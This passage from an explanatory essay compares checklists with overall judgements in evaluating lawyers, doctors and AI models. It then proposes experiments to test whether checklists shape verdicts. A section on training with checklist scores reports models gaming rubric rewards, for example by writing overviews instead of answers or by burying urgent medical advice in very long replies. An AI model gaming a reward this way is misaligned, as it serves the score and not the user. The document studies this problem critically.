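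This could be the first kind of failure. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the checklists and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities they had varied, but most of the matching criteria concerned completeness. Two answers can cover the same points and still differ a good deal in depth or nuance, so better checklists might have given better results.

The lawyers' results also show that agreement between raters is weak evidence of validity. Lawyers who scored the same answer on a checklist agreed moderately (coefficient .442), but their scores barely recovered the intended order. Two lawyers judging the same kind of pair, usually with different answers in it, favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, but the lawyers' pooled preferences recovered the order almost perfectly. The two agreement figures measure different things, so they aren't comparable.

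### Length as quality or as a distraction

The excellent answers were also typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers' 66.9% might therefore reflect a preference for longer answers, which would be the second kind of failure.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers redo 300 of their comparisons. The excellent answer was unchanged, but Claude had rewritten the weaker one to reverse the difference in length, so that one that had been 100 words shorter, for example, was now 100 words longer. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs the first time and 43.7% the second time.

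Yang and colleagues then assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else,

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q – L

so L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0. On this assumption, length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance, though with only 12 lawyers the figure could be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

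The assumption that nothing else changed is a strong one. If the excellent answer had 1,800 words and the intermediate one 900, the new version had to be about 2,700 words long. Claude may have added padding, which would make the answer worse, or useful analysis, which would make it better. If it added useful analysis, part of the estimated effect of length is really an effect of quality.

With length balanced in this way, the lawyers would have preferred the better answer 57.0% of the time, which is close to the checklists' 54.2%. These figures don't establish that the methods are equally good, because nobody repeated the checklist scoring with the lengths reversed. A longer answer has more chances to mention something on the list, so the checklist scores may have depended on length too.

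### Parts against whole, single answers against pairs

The two groups of judgements differed in more than the use of a checklist. The lawyers who gave preferences compared two whole answers side by side, while those who used the checklist judged one answer at a time, part by part.

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as a whole | not tested | comparative judgement |
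| Judged in parts | checklist scores | not tested |

Only two of the four cells are filled, so the results can't show which difference mattered. People may find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one. Translators also agreed more closely when they saw several versions on one screen, so seeing answers together probably explains part of the lawyers' result.

The results don't support another possible explanation, that experienced lawyers recognise qualities no checklist has put into words. If this explained the gap between the methods, the most senior lawyers should have gained most from giving preferences. Instead, the gap was smallest for those with 20 or more years of practice, though there were only seven of them. They chose the better answer only 55.7% of the time and ranked it higher on the checklist 50.6% of the time.

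No lawyer used the checklist to help choose between two answers, though many evaluations use checklists this way. Yang and colleagues suggest studying this use in future work. Their results are a good reason not to replace lawyers' preferences with totals from these checklists, but they provide little evidence on whether reading a checklist first would improve or worsen those preferences.

### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

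Medical schools have compared the two methods for decades because their examiners often use both. An examiner watches a student treat an actor playing a patient, fills in a checklist of steps, and gives a global rating, which is an overall verdict on the performance.

In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) studied 144 Dutch family doctors in training, who had to pass a 15-minute emergency scenario before working in an emergency department. One examiner filled in three forms for each doctor. The first was a yes/no checklist of whether the doctor carried out critical decisions, such as supplying oxygen, correctly and in time. The second was a competency scale, on which the examiner rated nine broader skills, such as communicating effectively with the patient, from 1 to 7. The third was a global rating from 1 to 10.

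The global rating correlated .85 with the competency scale but only .19 with the checklist. The competency scale also consists of sub-questions, so breaking the performance into parts can't by itself explain the checklist's low correlation. Examiners use the competency scale to judge how well the doctor did something and the checklist to record whether the doctor did it.

Both correlations need some correction. Checklist scores averaged 92%, 93% and 96% in three of the scenarios and 40% in the fourth, while global ratings were similar in all four. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, about 60% of the variation in checklist scores came from differences between scenarios. Among doctors given the same scenario, the correlation between checklist and global rating was about .36, which is still weak. The .85 is probably too high, because the same examiner filled in both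 forms, and their general impression of the doctor could have influenced both.

The checklist didn't make examiners more consistent either. Eight examiners watched videos of 22 of the doctors and marked them again. Agreement was .30 on whether decisions were correct and .39 on whether they were timely, compared with .50 for the global rating. In discussions afterwards, the examiners disagreed about which items were relevant, perhaps because they came from different specialties. Dankbaar and colleagues calculate that a reliable result would require 13 examiners for correctness, 5 for timeliness and 4 for the global rating.

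Scores on a separate multiple-choice test of medical knowledge correlated .27 with the global rating and .14 with the checklist. This slightly favours the global rating, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in a group of 142.

A checklist may also measure the wrong thing in experienced doctors. Hodges and colleagues concluded in 1999 that checklists don't capture increasing levels of experience and that examinations need global ratings (reported in Khan and Khan, 2025, *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*). Dankbaar and colleagues suggest this is because checklists reward thoroughness, which beginners use to solve problems but experts often don't need to be accurate. A doctor who recognises a stroke after three questions could lose points for the ten she didn't ask. This objection is weaker for beginners, who may need to show that they can be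 thorough before anyone trusts them to skip steps.

Khan and Khan found a much closer match between checklist scores and global ratings. They analysed two examinations, with 20 stations in total, taken by 93 fourth-year medical students in Saudi Arabia. The two measures shared between 35% and 87% of their variation, depending on the station, which corresponds to correlations of about .59 to .93. The lowest figure came from a station where the average checklist score was 98%, so the checklist scores had hardly any variation for the global ratings to match.

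The examiners filled in the checklist while they watched and gave the global rating at the end. In this parts-first order, the items an examiner has ticked may influence the rating, as Khan and Khan acknowledge. The high correlations could mean that both methods measured the same skill or that examiners restated the checklist in their ratings.

Khan and Khan nevertheless make a reasonable case for keeping checklists. A panel agrees in advance on what every student must do, and students' results were consistent from station to station in both examinations. When the two methods give different results, Khan and Khan recommend basing the pass-or-fail decision mainly on the checklist and using the global rating to help with borderline students. A checklist can also give more useful feedback, since a doctor who sees "supplies oxygen" marked "no" knows what to practise.

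### AI judges with checklists

AI models now do much of the judging in AI evaluation, and their developers often give them checklists to make them more consistent. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced rating scales with yes/no questions and raised the average agreement among 12 AI judges by 0.45. Its scores also correlated strongly with human judgements, which matters more than agreement among the AI judges, since they could agree because they share the same bias.

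Yang and colleagues also gave their legal tasks to eight AI judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better from comparisons than from checklists. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the higher-quality answer 89.0% of the time but gave it the higher checklist score only 46.5% of the time. This gap is not decisive evidence for overall verdicts, because a preference for long answers would produce the same result, and only the human lawyers repeated the test with the lengths reversed.

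The low checklist scores came partly from penalties. On average, GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent answers 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for what they did well, then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 for errors and irrelevant material. The excellent answers therefore had the lowest average total, at 7.3, compared with 7.5 for intermediate answers and 7.6 for good ones.

Whether a checklist helps also depends on what it breaks into parts. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked AI judges whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support a candidate answer. Some judges listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference, some listed the reference's claims and checked whether the candidate included them, and some judged the answer as a whole. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the intended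 label on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Candidate's claims | Answer as a whole | Reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| ASQA (questions with several meanings) | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

On the last two sets, the flawed candidates gave only half of the reference's answers. A judge who checks the candidate's claims one by one finds no errors, and the procedure doesn't prompt them to look for what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers this way. In the ibuprofen example, a judge who verified every sentence of Reply B would also fail to notice that it lacks a warning about the drug interaction. Judging the whole answer worked better, and checking the reference's claims worked best on ASQA.

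Zhang built the labels so that any omission counted against an answer, then labelled 60 cases by hand more leniently. By the more lenient labels, checking the candidate's claims did slightly better than judging the answer as a whole. The two sets of labels measure different things, so the better method depends on which one the evaluator wants to measure.

For capable AI judges, a long list of sub-questions may require more model calls without improving accuracy. *SESSE* (2026) describes a method that derives sub-questions from a judge's own past errors. The method was not significantly more or less accurate than asking for an overall verdict with reasoning, but its full version used about 282 model calls per example instead of one. Strong judges did as well with a fifth as many repetitions, which would still take more than 50 calls. The sub-question results did show why answers failed, and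 they exposed faults in the test itself. In *Thomson* (2026), a company paper, an AI judge's single overall score correlated only .35 with experts' ratings. Using criteria drawn from each question's reference answer improved accuracy, closing most of the gap to the level of agreement among experts.

Some evaluators use a checklist only when a judge seems unsure. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight AI models judge each item ten times, and added a checklist if the verdicts were inconsistent. They tested each model with six ways of writing the checklist, for 48 combinations in total. Selective use made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 when the models chose between two answers, but in none when they scored single answers.

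These judges worked through the checklist and then chose between the answers, an arrangement the lawyers never tried. Six of the eight models did worst on pairs when they had no checklist. This is some evidence that a checklist can improve a comparison, though the models were small or are now old, and humans may respond differently.

An AI judge's overall score may also depend on its part scores in a way that people's judgements do not. In *What makes the whole?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bhat and Varma tested four models on summaries, dialogues and essays. A combination of the part scores explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variation in overall scores. But the models ranked the importance of the parts very differently from people, with a rank correlation between –.07 and .20, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

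A fit this close suggests that the checklist has in effect replaced the overall judgement. But Bhat and Varma also damaged one quality of a text at a time, and found that a score can be easy to rebuild from its parts without responding properly to changes in them. The structure of the checklist explained 38.4% of the variation in how the judges combined the parts, while the choice of model explained 2.2%. Someone who wants to change how an AI judge weighs the parts should probably rewrite the checklist before switching models.

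### What a model learns from checklist scores

Developers also use scores to train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a checklist or from a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Flaws in a score do more damage in training than in evaluation, because an evaluator only scores existing answers, while training pushes the model towards new answers that score well, sometimes for the wrong reasons.

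*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues for training models with checklists. It uses narrow, objective requirements because a judge can check them easily and because undeserved rewards often harm training more than missed ones. Models trained this way followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. In early experiments, though, a model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which could satisfy the checklist without helping the user.

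Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the checklist. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge, and had three leading models recheck the results. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, all three checkers judged 39% unmet early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

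Judges mostly made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a point the answer never made, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, a judge might tick "mentions that the two drugs can interact" for a reply that only advises reading the packet.

Training with the strong judge didn't solve the whole problem. AI judges that used the checklist still preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the checklists, which mostly covered whether something was present and omitted other failings.

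*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage in medicine to adding up the criteria. In its experiments, an AI judge scored answers for "coverage", using detailed checklists like those used in training, and for "appropriateness", using separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an emergency referral was clear. The table gives the results for a small model, Qwen3-4B.

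| Version of the model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of criteria that must all hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the sum, the model wrote answers four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text. Cutting answers by 42% didn't change their appropriateness, so length alone wasn't the cause.

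Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the score, however badly the answer does on everything else. If a criterion has a weight of 1, raising the chance of meeting it by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected score. A reminder to drink water adds as much as the right decision about going to hospital with the same weight, and it is far easier to learn. An experiment on the untrained model's answers to 300 cases confirmed that the incentive was poor. Naming an additional item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

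Grouping changes the rate. Suppose three criteria with a weight of 1 each form a group that earns 3 points only if all of them hold, and they hold independently. If p2 and p3 are the chances of meeting the other two, raising the chance of meeting the first by 10 points adds

0.1 × 3 × p2 × p3

which is 0.243 if the others each hold 90% of the time and 0.003 if they hold 10% of the time. The model gains most by completing a group and almost nothing from isolated easy points. The version in the table also had a clause in each group that cancelled its points for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care.

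Two other versions kept the original criteria word for word. One grouped them and recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The other gave the judge the entire list, asked for one score, and recovered nearly 40%. The checklist still guided the judge there, but one overall judgement replaced the sum. This is the most direct evidence here that a composite score can do harm that the same checklist does not do when it only informs a verdict. However, the evidence comes from small models and AI judges, and even the best grouped version remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

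The damage also depends on the subject. When two AI judges compared answers without a checklist, both usually preferred the untrained model in medicine but preferred the trained one at least 98% of the time in creative and other writing. They disagreed completely about science. Several strengths can often make up for one weakness in a piece of writing, but the quality of advice about a sick baby may depend on a single decision.

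Overall preferences can help to repair a checklist. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that as the total score rose in training, scores for some qualities fell, because the model favoured the qualities with the most criteria. They reduced this problem by comparing answers on each quality separately. They also used overall preferences to find qualities missing from the checklist, and adding these generally produced better answers in chat, science and medicine. Evaluators who use this method should check what it adds, because if the preferences come from judges who like long answers, it may add length to the checklist.

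## How to test whether a checklist is shaping or replacing the verdict

Evaluators who use overall preferences to check a checklist need to know that the checklist didn't produce those preferences. Most evaluations can't show this, because every judge fills in the same form. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for example, 428 people compared pairs of AI-generated user interfaces on seven dimensions and on overall quality. The results don't show whether they would have made the same overall choices without the other seven questions. To find out, an evaluator has to give some judges a different form.

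### Four groups of judges

The evaluator can randomly assign each judge to one of four groups, or arms. With the ibuprofen replies, they would work like this:

| Arm | What each judge does |
|---|---|
| Overall question alone | Reads both replies and chooses one |
| Verdict-first | Chooses one and submits the choice, then answers the twelve sub-questions |
| Parts-first | Answers the twelve sub-questions, then chooses one |
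| Irrelevant checklist | Answers twelve questions that have nothing to do with quality, then chooses one |

The irrelevant questions might ask whether a reply has more than four paragraphs or contains a semicolon. Judges have to go back to the text to answer them, so they spend about as long on the replies as judges with the real checklist. If parts-first verdicts differ from those of judges given only the overall question, but irrelevant-checklist verdicts don't, the content of the checklist is responsible. If both arms differ in the same way, extra reading or tiredness is the likelier cause. The two replies should get the same number of yeses on the irrelevant questions, in case some judges count them anyway.

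Judges in all four arms should see the same pairs, and each judge should stay in one arm. Each arm also needs far more judges than the six teachers who scored essays parts-first in 2005, since high scores from a few generous judges can look like an effect of the form. If verdict-first judges match those who see only the overall question on the first pair but differ on later pairs, the likely cause is that they have begun to expect the sub-questions.

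More people also drop out when the form is longer. Mehr and Simmons (2024), in *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, ran ten experiments on customer ratings. In one about holiday rentals, 2% of participants dropped out when they were asked only for an overall rating, 5% when they were also asked to rate specific features, and 8% when they were asked to write a comment instead of rating features. If impatient judges leave one arm more than another, the arms are no longer comparable. A tedious practice task at the start should make most of these judges leave before they are randomly assigned to an arm.

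### Five measurements

The simplest way to measure shaping is to measure how much verdicts shift between arms. An evaluator who only counts wins for one AI system could miss the shift, because the checklist may push judges towards that system in some pairs and away from it in others. It is safer to have a separate panel answer the sub-questions first, and then count how often the verdicts in each arm favour the reply with the higher composite score. If the figure is 55% with the overall question alone and 60% in the parts-first arm, and the gap is too large to be chance, the checklist has shaped the verdicts.

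When a checklist shifts verdicts, it can make them worse. In Mehr and Simmons's last experiment, people imagined a disappointing restaurant meal. Those who also rated the food, service, ambiance and value gave it 3.4 stars out of ten overall, compared with 2.7 from those who gave only an overall rating. But they were no more willing to go there or recommend it, and their overall ratings predicted that willingness less well (a correlation of .56 rather than .67).

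The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Mehr and Simmons found that people became more lenient overall once they had somewhere else to record a bad feature. *When the Stars Shine Too Bright* (Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues, 2020) found that overall ratings moved towards the average of the feature ratings, whether that raised or lowered them. Mehr and Simmons suggest that the direction depends on what people have already noticed. A diner already knows that the service was bad, but people watching a short film may not think about its weak story until a form asks them to rate it. The test pairs should therefore include both obvious flaws and flaws that judges are likely to miss.

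To test for replacement, the evaluator must also measure how well the sub-question answers predict the verdicts. Judges who saw only the overall question gave no such answers, so the evaluator has to predict their verdicts (V0) from the separate panel's answers. The evaluator should predict the parts-first verdicts (V1) from the panel's answers too, not from the judges' own. A judge's own answers share her tastes and her halo effect, so they would fit her verdict better than a stranger's even if the checklist had changed nothing. If the panel's answers predict V1 better than V0, the checklist has drawn verdicts towards the features it lists.

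Predicting verdicts accurately from sub-question answers is, on its own, weak evidence that the checklist has replaced the verdict. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two AI replies to their own queries. Only one reply drew on stored information about them. The participants answered no sub-questions, yet a statistical model that compared the replies on about a dozen features predicted the clear preferences of people it had not been trained on with 72.8% accuracy. The model had an advantage, because an AI system had derived the features from other participants' choices. Even so, an evaluator who got 72.8% from judges with a checklist, and had no V0 for comparison, might easily have concluded that the checklist had replaced the verdict.

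To test for replacement in effect, the evaluator can predict V1 from each judge's own answers, then add to the model the share of judges who chose each reply when asked only the overall question. If this improves predictions for new pairs, the parts-first verdicts contain something that the sub-question answers lack. The model has to allow for rules such as "harm always decides", or the evaluator will mistake a simple rule that the model can't represent for independent judgement. If predictions don't improve, judges may only be restating their answers, or the checklist may happen to cover everything they care about.

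The evaluator can distinguish those two explanations by planting a flaw that no sub-question covers. They take two good replies and delete from one the sentence that says whether this person should take ibuprofen. None of the twelve sub-questions asks whether the reply answers the question, so the flawed reply's composite score should stay the same. If 80% of judges choose the intact reply when asked only the overall question, but only 60% do in the parts-first arm, the checklist has kept some judges from acting on a serious fault. The evaluator can then remove the replies from the screen and ask whether either had left out anything important. Among judges who chose the flawed reply, those who mention the missing answer noticed the fault but gave it little or no weight, and the rest probably never noticed it.

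Some judges may notice the flaw but have nowhere to record it, so they mark the reply down for its order or accuracy instead. Food researchers call this "dumping". *Dumping effects measured in cream cakes* describes an attempt to measure it by varying how many qualities people rated besides saltiness. Dumping would make a verdict look as if it only restated the sub-question answers, when the flaw had influenced both. The evaluator should therefore check whether the deletion changed any of the twelve answers.

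The opposite test adds a trivial difference that one sub-question does cover. The evaluator takes two replies that judges like about equally and adds "Source: a medical website" to one. The line gives the reader nothing to check, but it earns a yes for naming a source. If about half of the judges choose that reply when given the overall question alone or the irrelevant checklist, but 70% choose it in the parts-first arm, the sub-question has led judges to overvalue the line. Judges who reward the empty source and also overlook the missing answer are probably just following the checklist.

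The last measurement is how much time and how many words judges spend on the overall verdict alone, not the whole form. Judges given the irrelevant checklist are a fair comparison because they have also read the replies and answered twelve questions before reaching the overall question. If they typically take 25 seconds to answer it and parts-first judges take five, the parts-first judges either weighed the features earlier or didn't weigh them at all. Two things help to tell which: pairs where the answers to the sub-questions conflict, and reasons that the evaluator requests without warning. In those reasons, the evaluator should count the words that compare one feature with another.

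Asking judges how hard they tried is a poor way to test whether a checklist is replacing their verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, asked people a single question about how much mental effort they had put into an evaluation. A judge who has just answered twelve sub-questions may honestly report a lot of effort without having given the verdict any thought.

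### How many judgements it takes

To tell two win rates p1 and p2 apart, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1(1 – p1) + p2(1 – p2)) / (p1 – p2)²

judgements. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For 60% and 55%,

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

or about 6,120 for all four arms. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing AI models, does the same kind of calculation.

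People used to comparing two AI systems may be surprised by how many judgements this test needs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many are needed to show that a win rate differs from 50%. For a true rate of 60%, that is about 263 at 90% power. Telling 60% from 55% at the same power takes about 2,050 in each arm, because the gap is half as large and chance affects both rates.

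An experiment with only 300 independent judgements per arm would detect the five-point shift about 24% of the time. Lee warns that inconclusive human evaluations often reflect too few judgements rather than equal systems, and the same caution applies to a finding that a checklist "made no significant difference". The planted-flaw test needs far fewer judgements, about 79 independent ones per arm to tell 80% from 60%, so an evaluator who can collect only a small number could start with that test.

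All these numbers assume independent judgements, but a judge who likes short replies will favour them in pair after pair. If each judge gives m judgements, and any two of hers have a correlation of r, the evaluator needs

1 + (m – 1)r

times as many. With 30 judgements each and an r of only .05, that is 2.45 times as many, or about 3,750 per arm from 125 judges. With ten judgements each, it is about 2,220 per arm from 222 judges. For *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), 106 people gave 3,180 judgements, or 30 each. If r were .05, these would be worth about 1,300 independent judgements, fewer than a single arm needs here. The study had a different purpose, ranking 24 transcription systems, and simulations had suggested that 80 people would be enough for that. The analysis must also treat each judge's answers as a block. *evalci* does this by resampling whole groups of related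 observations, since treating them as separate makes the result look more precise than it is.

Adding judges doesn't make up for having few pairs. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, had 100 people compare AI-written answers with real ones from question-and-answer websites. On one set of 132 pairs they collected 13,200 judgements, and the majority preferred the AI answer in 67.4% of pairs. The 95% interval ran from 59.0% to 74.8% despite the many judgements, because its width depends on the number of pairs. Having few pairs matters less when comparing arms of a test that share the same pairs, but the result may not hold for other kinds of question if the pairs are few or alike.

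### How noisy verdicts are without a checklist

Some of the noise comes from judges changing their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. They were asked only the overall question, so a checklist didn't cause the changes.

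Suppose that each judge has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p each time. The chance of choosing the same reply twice is

p² + (1 – p)²

which equals .68 when p is .8. If f is the share of judges whose usual favourite is reply A, A's win rate is then

0.8f + 0.2(1 – f) = 0.2 + 0.6f

so a shift of five points in the win rate means that more than 8 judges in 100 have changed their usual favourite.

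A checklist could also shift the win rate by making judges more consistent, without changing anyone's favourite. If two-thirds of judges usually prefer A, A wins 60% of the time when judges pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, and 63% when they pick it 90% of the time. That increase would look like a change in preference, so every arm should repeat some pairs a few days later to measure consistency. The repeats also help test whether the checklist is replacing the verdict. If judges pick their usual favourite only 80% of the time, but their own sub-question answers predict their verdicts 95% of the time, they are probably restating those answers as verdicts, or a passing mood is affecting both.

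The 68.0% is a rough figure. With 75 choices, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the choices came from only ten people. Judges could also answer on the repeat that the replies were about the same, which counted as a change. The rate would probably have been higher if they had been forced to pick one.

### Choosing a design by what it protects

An evaluator who can't run the experiment, or who runs it and finds a problem, has several ways to keep verdicts and sub-question answers from affecting each other.

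| Design choice | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the verdict before the sub-questions appear | The verdict from the sub-questions | The verdict may colour the sub-question answers |
| Use separate judges for the parts and the whole | Each set of answers from the other | Nobody can compare a judge's verdict with her own answers |
| Ask an open question about anything unlisted | Features missing from the checklist | More work for judges and for whoever reads the comments |
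| Give each judge a rotating subset of sub-questions | The pooled verdict from any one sub-question | No judge has a complete composite score |
| Tell judges to treat the questions as separate | Possibly both sets of answers | Almost none, but it may not work |

Putting the overall question first on the page doesn't stop the checklist from affecting the verdict. In several of Mehr and Simmons's experiments, the feature ratings changed the overall rating above them. In a supplementary experiment, telling people that they would rate specific features on a later page was enough to change it. Judges therefore shouldn't know about the checklist until they have given their verdicts. When each judge has many pairs, the evaluator can collect all the verdicts first, then have the judges go through the same pairs again with the checklist. This takes longer because they have to reread everything, and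 their earlier verdicts may still influence their checklist answers, as there were hints of in the wine study.

Using separate judges for the two tasks also avoids that problem, and it suits an evaluator who wants a verdict and developer feedback that don't influence each other. If a small extra group did both tasks, the evaluator could still compare some verdicts with the same judges' answers.

An open question probably works best before the checklist, while judges still have their own concerns in mind, but writing can also change a verdict. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, people recalled a restaurant visit and rated it either before or after writing a review of at least 30 words. Satisfied diners averaged 4.86 out of 5 when they rated first and 4.21 when they wrote first, while dissatisfied diners averaged 1.87 and 2.24. At least one published figure must be wrong, because a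 mean of 4.86 on a five-point scale is incompatible with the reported standard deviation of 0.92. A second experiment found smaller differences in the same directions, so the pattern may be real. If it is, an evaluator who puts an open question first should expect less extreme scores.

Rotating subsets also let the evaluator estimate the effect of a single sub-question. If each judge gets three of the twelve sub-questions at random, the evaluator can compare the verdicts of judges who were asked about sources with the verdicts of those who weren't. Detecting a five-point effect of one sub-question would take about 4,050 independent judgements in total. However, a short list may steer each judge more strongly. Schneider and colleagues expected this because a few features can give a lopsided picture that a fuller list would correct. The evaluator should also shuffle the sub-questions in the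 same way in every arm, since Ares and Jaeger found that people ticked fewer terms in a random list than in one grouped by sense.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used the simplest method. Their judges saw two questions on one page, which answer looked more human and which they would prefer to endorse, and were told to treat them as separate judgements. The majority chose differently on the two questions in 44% to 57% of pairs, depending on how the AI answers were written. Judges were therefore not simply repeating themselves, but one question could still have influenced the other, for example by making judges feel they should give each answer a win. Every judge got the instruction, so the study can't show whether it worked, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out priming. Giving the instruction to a random half of the parts-first judges would test it with little extra work.

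### Why advice on order conflicts

Asking for the overall verdict first protects the verdict judges would reach without a checklist, while asking the sub-questions first aims at a better-informed one, as in Kahneman's interviews. Food researchers have a similar dispute about whether to ask consumers how much they like a product and to describe it together. Jaeger and colleagues attribute that dispute partly to different views of what consumers can do. Whether someone sees a checklist as help or interference depends on how much they think judges notice without one.

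The four-arm experiment can show how far apart the two verdicts are, but not which one is better. The two planted tests can't either, because they can detect only harm done by the checklist. An evaluator who has to choose an order should also plant a serious flaw that the checklist covers, such as a missing warning about the interaction. Suppose the checklist raises the share of judges who choose the safer reply from 50% to 80%, but lowers the share who spot the missing answer from 80% to 60%. Parts-first order would then be worth using if the listed faults are at least as common and as serious as the unlisted ones. The evaluator could also add a sub-question about whether the reply answers the question.
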